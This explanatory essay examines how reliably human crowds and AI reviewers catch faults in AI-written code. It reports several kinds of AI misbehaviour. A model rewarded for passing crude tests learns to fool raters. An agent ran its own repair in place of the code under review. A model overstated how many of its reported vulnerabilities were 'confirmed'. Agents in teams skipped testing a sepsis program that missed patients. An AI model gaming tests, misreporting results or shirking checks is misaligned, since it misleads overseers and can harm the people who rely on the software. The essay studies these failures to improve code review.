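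The study covered the programming task only briefly, and nobody appears to have repeated it. The software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which may help explain why the model did not learn to write more correct programs. It also limited the length of the model's answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. These flaws don't account for the main result, though. A model rewarded for passing simple tests will learn to pass them, and will fool raters who rely on those tests. The 18-point rise in false approvals comes from one small model with an unusually crude reward, and does not predict how today's models behave.

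### Why the misses may coincide

If the raters in that experiment had erred independently, a majority of five would have caught 84% of the wrong programs before training and 54% afterwards. A majority of 21 would have caught 98% and 58%. So the lower hit rate alone would have made repeating the check with more raters much less useful.

Raters may do worse than that. Code that survives because raters approve of it will tend to be wrong where raters don't look, so they will tend to miss the same faults. This is an inference, not a measured result.

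The effect can occur without training. Suppose an AI model writes 100 faulty programs, 80 with a fault that 90% of raters notice and 20 with a fault that only 20% notice. A team has one rater check each program and keeps those the rater approves. On average, the team keeps 8 programs with an easy-to-notice fault and 16 with a hard-to-notice one. The table shows what happens if new raters then check the remaining 24.

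| | All 100 faulty programs | The 24 that one rater approved |
|---|---|---|
| One rater finds the fault | 76% | 43% |
| Majority of 5 finds it | 80% | 37% |
| Majority of 21 finds it | 80% | 33% |
| All 5 raters miss it | 7% | 22% |

Adding raters improves results slightly on the original programs and worsens them on the approved ones. The formula for the effective number of raters would not show this difference, because it treats five raters as equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones in both cases. The results differ because the mix of faults has changed. Training can change the mix further, since a model that has learned what raters approve will write more of the kind of code that passed their checks.

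The experiment by Wen and colleagues can't confirm this. They report the correlation between two raters' verdicts, but raters can agree when both are right or both are wrong. A proper test would have at least five people separately judge each wrong program the model wrote before and after training, and count how many programs all of them approve. With five raters and false-approval rates of 29.6% before training and 47.9% after, independent errors would produce unanimous approval of 0.2% and 2.5% of the wrong programs. If the raters unanimously approved close to 0.2% before training but, say, 15% after, training would have made their errors coincide more often. Repeating the test with a model trained on real correctness would show whether training for approval was the cause.

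If the inference is right, a requester should avoid using the same kind of rater, with the same instructions, both to train a model and to check its code. Raters with a different focus, or AI critics that point out possible faults, may notice what the first group missed. Gold questions can help measure the problem only if they include faults that earlier raters missed.

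## Which faults in AI-written code show in a single fragment

Adding raters does not help if none of them can see the fault. Some faults show in the fragment alone. Others show only when a rater can compare the fragment with the specification (the written statement of what the program should do), see code from several files together, or watch the program run. Asking raters a question also reveals nothing new if only someone who already knew about the fault would think to ask it.

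### Five faults and the questions that would expose them

Suppose an AI model writes a booking system for the museum. One loop adds up the prices in an order:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < len(prices) - 1:
    total = total + prices[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so the last of three prices is item 2. The loop stops before reaching it, so the total is missing that price. A rater needs only these lines, because the name "total" shows their purpose. The question "Does this loop deal with every item, including the first and the last?" would expose the fault. Software could attach this question to every loop in a program, so nobody would have to know about the fault beforehand. The question would also cause some false alarms, since some loops stop early on purpose.

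The next fault is a misread requirement. The museum gives groups one free ticket for every ten they pay for:

```
free_tickets = group_size // 10
```

The "//" operator divides and drops the remainder. A group of ten therefore gets one free ticket and pays for nine, when it should pay for ten. The line would be correct if every tenth ticket were free, so a rater has to see the museum's actual rule. The question's writer needs to know the rule and which line applies it, but not the fault. "How many tickets should a group of ten pay for?" is a safer question than "Does this line follow the rule?", which might lead raters to repeat the misreading. A writer who tries every number in the rules would ask about a group of ten anyway.

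In the third case, a check is missing:

```
def refund(order):
    pay(order.customer, order.price)
    order.status = "refunded"
```

The function never checks whether the museum has already refunded the order, so a customer who asks twice gets two refunds. Both lines work, so a rater asked about either could correctly answer that it has no fault. A better question is "The museum refunds each order only once. Which line makes sure of this?" Anyone who has that rule in writing could ask it. Someone writing questions without the rule could still ask of every function that moves money, "What happens if this runs twice for the same order?"

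The fourth fault lies between two components that use different date formats:

```
# booking page
booking["date"] = visit.strftime("%d/%m/%Y")

# ticket server
visit = datetime.strptime(booking["date"], "%m/%d/%Y")
```

Suppose a booking page writes 3 April 2027 as 03/04/2027, but the server reads the month first and books the visitor in for 4 March. Each line is valid by itself. The question "Do these two lines put the day and month in the same order?" would expose the fault, but whoever writes it must know that both lines handle the same date. Software that traces data through a program could find such pairs of lines.

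Some faults can't be found even by reading the whole program. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Pytest, a popular testing tool. A contributor made it recognise separate Python installations by a standard marker file. The change passed review, but installations made with a tool called conda don't contain that file, and users reported the problem 23 days later. Asking whether the change worked with conda would have exposed the problem, but only someone who knew that users had conda would have asked. A project that keeps a list of the systems it supports can run its tests automatically on each, which is more reliable than asking raters.

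### How common the different faults are

No study appears to have sorted the faults in AI-written code by what a person must see to notice them. The broadest source on types of fault is *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), whose November 2026 revision covers 126 studies. The last column of the table is a rough sorting of this kind, based on the survey's descriptions.

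| Category | Studies that report it | What a rater usually has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: wrong result or wrong feature | 83% | The fragment and its specification |
| Stability: crashes, slowness, code that is hard to maintain | 59% | Often the fragment alone; for slowness, the running program |
| Syntax: code that breaks the rules of the language | 48% | Nothing, because the computer rejects the code |
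| System: memory, files, databases, settings | under 30% | Several files or the running program |
| Faults in tests | 9% | The test and the specification |

The percentages are shares of studies that mention a category, not shares of faults, so a category can score highly because researchers are interested in it. The survey also leaves out studies that focus mainly on security and has little on coding agents, with thirteen studies of GitHub Copilot, three of Cursor and one of Claude Code. Gao and colleagues suggest that simple faults become rarer as models improve while logic errors remain, but they warn that researchers have studied some models much more than others.

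Data on agents also support this. The agent in *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) failed to solve 126 tasks. In 115 of them, its repair fitted cleanly into the program but did not make the failing tests pass. Raters who look for code that seems broken will find little wrong with such repairs.

Very little faulty code would be wrong regardless of what the programmer intended. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,068 faults from 100 open-source projects and used an AI agent to look for evidence that the behaviour was wrong. For all but two of the faults it classified, the agent relied on something in the project that showed the intended behaviour. Existing tests provided evidence for 88% of the faults, consistency with other code for 82% and descriptions attached to functions for 58%. The two exceptions were a clash between operations running at the same time and a read past the end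 of the data.

Some of this evidence may be right next to the fault, as the name "total" is in the loop. But the result suggests that a question should normally state what the code is for. The result also excludes the most obscure faults, because the researchers had already discarded the 40% of candidates that the AI judges did not all agree someone could discover from the project alone. These projects were not specifically AI-written, and neither was the Java application in which Adriano and Puri could recognise only about one fault in ten from the source code.

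### Missing code

A program that generates one question per existing line generates none about missing lines. The 2016 Java experiment counted missing code as located only because a failing test exposed a related line. With a silent defect, no test fails, so no related line is exposed this way.

Some missing checks are still easy to ask about because, unlike in the refund function, an existing line fails without them. Gao and colleagues reprint a Java method by ChatGPT that swaps two items in a list but doesn't handle positions that don't exist. The line that fetches item i fails if the list is too short, so the question "What happens if i is too large?" applies to that specific line.

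This difference may explain a pattern that Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found in *PROBE*. They collected 2,457 faults that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months. They then had AI agents search earlier versions of the projects for faults.

| Type of fault | Share of programmers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
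| Extreme value not handled, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing branch for a kind of input the program supports | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

The agents mostly worked by reading the code, and they tended to report wrong lines and lines that break on unusual input. Programmers more often fixed cases that the code had left out. Most of the faults the agents reported were real, so the two groups found different faults. Human raters might not show the same pattern, but they would face the same difficulty.

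Omissions are common in AI-written code. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 170 pieces of agent-written code that passed functional checks but were insecure. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 48% of them and introduced a new weakness in 31%. In the other 21%, the protection was inadequate. These shares may not apply to other code, because many of the tasks were to add a missing protection and all the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

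Patel and colleagues tested newer models on 212 tasks from real projects. For each task, a programmer had once made the requested change and introduced a fault that somebody later fixed. On average, eleven models completed the task without that fault only 15% of the time. When the researchers described the fault to five of the models, those models fixed it 91% of the time. In 129 of the 212 tasks, the fault produced a wrong result without an error message.

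One of these faults took a single line to fix, yet all eleven models missed it. The task was to change the order of two steps in a library. After the change, the library read the output of a user's function twice. Some functions produce output that can only be read once, so for those the second reading found nothing. Someone who didn't know about the fault could have asked "Does anything read this output twice?", but only by thinking about how users' functions behave. Thinking of that question was the difficult part, because the models could nearly always make the repair once they knew what was wrong.

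### Faults that survive a demonstration

A program can also look finished when somebody tries it out. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who program with AI and watched 14 developers build a small application. They report three faults that survived a working demonstration:

- The AI model had installed outdated packages (ready-made code from other programmers).
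- The backend, which runs on a server, and the frontend, which runs in the user's browser, no longer agreed on the data they exchanged.
- A fix had silently disabled input validation, the code that rejects unacceptable entries.

According to Latif and colleagues, only participants who set aside time to read the code caught these faults. Across the survey, people who read AI-written code more carefully reported accepting faulty code less often (a correlation of −0.53). Only 25% said they read every line thoroughly, while 73% ran the code and checked the output.

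Each of the three examples comes from one person, and the survey answers are self-reports, so they are modest evidence that reading code works better than running it. A demonstration that included even one input the program should reject would probably have revealed the disabled validation. The readers also knew the project and could see whole files, unlike raters who are given a single fragment.

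The three faults require different questions. A package's version number is on one line, and a rater can answer "Is this version current?" without knowing about the fault. Software can look up the answer, so there is no reason to pay raters for it. To spot a mismatch between frontend and backend, a rater needs to see code from both, as with the museum's date formats.

Whether the disabled validation shows in a single fragment depends on how the fix disabled it. If the fix deleted the check, the new version has no line to ask about, but the diff still shows the deleted one. A program could show reviewers every deletion with the question, "This change removes the following check. Does anything else still do its job?" Questions for reviewing a change should therefore cover the lines it removes as well as those it adds. This would not have helped with the refund function, which never had a check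 to delete.

### Questions from the specification

A requester can find missing code by generating questions from the specification instead of from the program. The museum's price list has five rules, including free entry for children under 3, and each rule gives a question such as "Which lines let children under 3 in free?" For the ticket function, the answer is "none", and the requester can ask the question without already suspecting a fault.

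The main drawback is that a rater can only answer "none" after reading everything, which takes a minute for ten lines but is impossible for a large program. Software or an AI model could first suggest the lines that seem to carry out each rule, and raters could then judge whether they do. A rule with no plausible lines would go to a programmer. If this first step misses the right lines, the programmer gets a false alarm. If it suggests lines that merely look relevant, raters may accept them, much as raters overlooked missing evidence in Ought's film-review experiment.

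The nearest evidence on how much such questions might add comes from AI agents that repaired faults. Lieret and colleagues gave an agent the lines that needed changing for 684 of their faults, one at a time. The best model repaired 39% of these faults, and 87% when it also got the original report of what was wrong. The agent could read the rest of the project in both cases, so pointing at the right lines was often not enough. But a report of a failure reveals more about the fault than a rule does, so a question that quotes only the rule would probably help less.

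Specifications are also incomplete. Nobody had written a rule about conda for Pytest, and Yuan and colleagues traced nearly half of the visible faults in their study to something the request left open. A prompt can help without naming a particular fault, although most of the faults remained when Patel and colleagues told agents to consider unstated edge cases. The share of tasks completed without the later fault rose from 18% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 25% to 33% for Claude Opus 5, but fell from 17% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 5.

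### Questions about the boundary between components

A requester can check for faults between components by asking about each piece of data that passes from one to another, but the number of questions grows quickly. A program with 20 components that each exchange data with three others has 30 connections. If each connection carries five values, checking only their format takes 150 questions. Getting five answers to each question, at the Java experiment's $1.19 per answer, would cost about $890. Questions about units, or about what an empty value means, would add to the cost.

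A rater doesn't have to see both sides of a mismatch. One group could say in what order one line writes the day, month and year, another group could say in what order a second line reads them, and a computer could compare the answers. This doubles the number of questions, but each one concerns a single fragment and has a definite answer. Nobody appears to have tested this method on code, and it would miss any fault that depends on the order in which components run.

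Software should do as much of this comparison as possible. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined agent-written repairs that projects had accepted, and found that nearly half of the bugs detected by automatic rules were function calls with the wrong number of inputs. Noticing this requires seeing both the call and the function, which are often in different files, but a computer can easily count the inputs in each. It can also check that the call and the function both treat a date as text. It usually can't tell whether "03/04/2027" is in March or April, so raters should get questions of that kind.

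## Using AI models as the cheap raters

Adriano and van der Hoek recruited their workers on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, many workers had already moved to rivals such as Prolific, and newer firms offer vetted workers and expert labelling instead of tasks at a few cents each. Kauffman (2026), a former worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that people who lived on their Mechanical Turk income had about a month's notice. Anyone repeating the Java experiment will have to recruit elsewhere, probably at a higher price.

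### Raters who consult the same model

People paid to give their own answers may now use AI to produce them. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained software to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT, and estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of their summaries. The sample was only 46 summaries by 44 workers, and a chatbot can do this task in seconds.

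Newer figures depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that when the same five-minute survey was run with about 50 people on each of two platforms, 8% of respondents were flagged for AI use on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 11% of Prolific workers admitted, when asked directly, that they had used AI on a submission at least once. Chat histories donated by 408 regular ChatGPT users showed that a few workers accounted for most of the use. Requesters rarely noticed. Payment decisions were known for 60 submissions in which workers had used AI against explicit instructions, and requesters paid for all of them.

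None of these studies involved code. A bare "yes" or "no" would make AI use even harder to detect, because it leaves no text to analyse.

Copying from a good model may make a rater more accurate. The trouble is that everyone who copies from the same model also copies its mistakes. Suppose that people and the model are equally accurate, and that the model gives everyone the same answer. The correlation between two raters' errors is then the chance that both copied, which is the square of the share who copy. The formula for correlated raters gives these results:

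| Share of raters who copy | Correlation | Twenty raters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.01 | 17.8 |
| 33% | 0.11 | 6.5 |
| 46% | 0.21 | 4.0 |
| 84% | 0.70 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the requester pays twenty people but gets little more than one opinion, which would have cost far less to get directly from the model.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI tried asking a model directly in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on faults in code:

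1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, planted subtle faults in it and described each one as if they had caught it in a review.
2. They tried each fault on an existing AI critic, aiming for faults that it missed in at least one of three attempts.
3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing where the fault was.
4. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

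Planting the faults made the rankings more reliable. When contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less often, and critics trained only on those rankings performed much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted faults than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For faults that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent faults and raised trivial objections much more often than people did.

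Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own reviews, but contained fewer invented faults. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing bad findings.

McAleese and colleagues used short code that never spanned several files in this experiment. They did not test faults spread across many lines of a program.

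### What review agents find in whole changes

Current AI reviewers can search a whole project. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had a fault that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the faults before the change was accepted, and the other half were found afterwards. A fault counted as found by the AI reviewer if it was among its top five findings.

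| Model | Faults found | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 44% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | $2.97 |

The best result rose from 48% for a model available in February 2026 to 72% for one available in July, and stronger models have come out since. But agents did much worse on two large private codebases, partly because only 23% of the faults there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Even in the open-source projects, most faults required looking beyond the change, and a rater asked about one fragment would see only part of the change.

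Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 96% of runs but correctly diagnosed the fault in only 56%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the description of the change. A requester might avoid some such errors by hiding these comments from raters and stating the requirement independently.

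Other tests give lower figures. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), agents identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues report that the strongest agents they tested found about a third of known defects, while Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The tests differ in their faults, models and scoring, so the gaps between their results are weak evidence about progress over time.

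### One function, one verdict

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tests the closest AI equivalent to a microtask. Six models, most of them small and inexpensive, were given short Python or Java functions with written requirements and judged whether each function met them. On average, they caught 99% of the faulty functions. Their false-alarm rate was initially measured at 10.6%, but many of the functions labelled correct turned out to be faulty, and correcting the answer key lowered the rate to 3.7%.

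In the earlier example of 1,000 fragments with ten faults, a model with these rates that checked each fragment once would find 9.9 of the faults and raise 37 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be right. The majority vote of five human raters would find 6.8 faults and raise 57 false alarms. The human rates were assumed, but real people would have to be very accurate to match the models on code like this.

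Most code is harder to judge than Farrag's functions, which were self-contained programming exercises that each came with a requirement. They were also from public collections, so the models may have seen them in training. The gap between 99% here and 72% for whole changes can't be attributed to splitting alone, because the faults were different too. Measuring the benefit of splitting would require giving the same models the same faults, both in whole changes and as small checks.

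When Farrag also asked for an explanation and a repair, the false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 5.9%, but the hit rate hardly changed. A bare verdict is therefore slightly better for counting votes. A programmer who has to act on the verdict may still prefer the longer answer, since 93% of the repairs offered for faulty functions passed the tests.

The choice of model mattered more than the wording. Before the answer key was corrected, false-alarm rates ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. A requester can measure these differences with gold questions before choosing a model.

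### Which findings are real

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI is better at finding faults than at establishing which of its findings are real. In one of its examples, from May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but curl's maintainers accepted only one. Five findings are too few to estimate how often such reports are wrong, but other evidence also supports the paper's conclusion.

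*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compares ways to sort 200 software warnings, 40 of them real faults and 160 false alarms. Two systems that left the final decision to an AI model dismissed 127 and 124 of the false alarms, but they also dismissed 14 and 18 of the real faults. A third system used the model only to prepare each warning for a conventional analysis program, which made the decision. It dismissed 102 false alarms and no real faults. Using one AI model to filter out another's false alarms can therefore discard many of the faults the first one found.

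A finding that the answer key marks as a false alarm can also be a real fault. In Farrag's experiment, at least one model rejected 135 of the 424 functions labelled correct when it also had to explain and repair them. On closer examination, 77 of the 135 were faulty, many only when given extreme numbers, and another 29 had ambiguous requirements. People reading the code in the usual way might have voted to keep the wrong labels.

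Running the original code on the input that supposedly breaks it can settle many of these disputes. Farrag also tested an agent that could execute programs. In 168 of the 171 runs in which it used commands, the agent replaced the function under review with its own repair and ran only that. This showed whether the repair worked, but not whether the original function had failed. A requester should therefore ask for a specific input, the expected result and the result from the unchanged code.

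### Why a panel of models adds so little

Asking the same model again is cheap but rarely changes the answer. Farrag sent each of 3,341 requests to the same model twice, and the verdict changed only 2.6% of the time, so a model that misses a fault will usually miss it again.

Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable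 models make more similar mistakes.

These percentages do not carry over directly to yes/no questions, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match. The relevant measure is how often models are wrong about the same fragment. Kohli's 2026 study, which used language tasks, is a better guide. Its nine AI models were equivalent to about two independent raters, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44.

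Models that miss the same faults are especially harmful when one checks code the other wrote. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. A requester should therefore avoid having a model check its own code, though another company's model may still miss some of the same faults.

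Yang and colleagues tested whether several reviews of the same change find more faults than one. An AI agent merged the reviews into a single list, and only the top five findings counted.

| Method | Faults found | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|
| One review by GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models | 60% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | $9.77 |
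| One review by GPT-5.6 Sol, told to be comprehensive | 63% | $1.59 |

Changing the instructions worked as well as buying five reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. Mixing models worked no better than asking one model three times. The new instructions did not help Claude Opus 5, though, so a requester has to retest a prompt whenever the model changes.

Giving more weight to better checkers may make a panel more accurate than a plain vote. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines many weak AI checkers to choose among several answers to the same question, and gives more weight to the checkers it estimates to be more accurate. On one set of college-level multiple-choice questions, the curves fitted to its results level off at 84% correct as the number of answers grows, compared with 72% for taking the most common answer.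 On a harder set, Weaver levels off at 69%, slightly below the 72% for an unweighted panel. These figures are projections, and the questions had definite right answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging code.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Models that work together can also check less than one model working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others one agent managed eight programmer agents, each responsible for one part.

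With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five points for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility, where people who would act if they were alone leave a problem to others. The three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the gap much less well in a second task, recommending news articles.

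Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A split code review could fail in the same way, because every part can have a reviewer while nobody checks the whole. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it.

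Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were building software rather than answering separate questions. A rater who doesn't know that others will get the same question can't rely on them to answer it, so a requester should not mention the other raters. The requester should also assign one rater to test the assembled program.

### What people could still add

Models can now answer most questions about fragments faster and more cheaply than people can. The median change in Yang and colleagues' test had 189 changed lines. At the Java experiment's rates, asking people each question once about that many lines would cost about $137.

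| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking a typical change once | About $137 | $0.13 to $2.97 |
| Time | About seven hours for one answer to each of 129 questions | About 4 to 10 minutes per change |
| Independence, in Kohli's language tasks | Ten people are worth four to six raters | Nine models are worth about two |
| Responsibility for the verdict | Nobody in an anonymous crowd; a named reviewer can take it | None; a person or company has to take it |

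People's main remaining advantage as raters is that their mistakes differ from the models'. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 found 80% of the faults that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. This implies a correlation of about 0.17 between human and AI errors, well below the 0.44 among Kohli's models, though the tasks differed. Together, people and Opus 5 found 82% of the faults, but that figure combines separate reviews, and the test was designed so that human reviewers had caught half of the faults. Nobody tested how well people and agents work as a team.

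Limited human time is best spent on the fragments that models flag. Suppose models check the 1,000 fragments with a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. They flag about 44 fragments, few enough for a programmer to read them all. Nearly three faults remain among the other 956, but a programmer who reads 50 of these at random has only about a 14% chance of finding even one. The programmer would do better to check connections between files, rules that no fragment seems to implement, and whether the code will be easy to maintain. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than agents at spotting maintainability problems.

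People can also write and check the gold questions that measure the models' error rates. This work needs care, because in Farrag's case dozens of functions that had passed an audit were still faulty.

Finally, someone has to answer for accepting the code. Yang and colleagues would let AI both write and review code without human supervision only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For anything more serious, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. That person needs enough time to investigate doubtful findings and the authority to reject the change, even if every rater has approved it.
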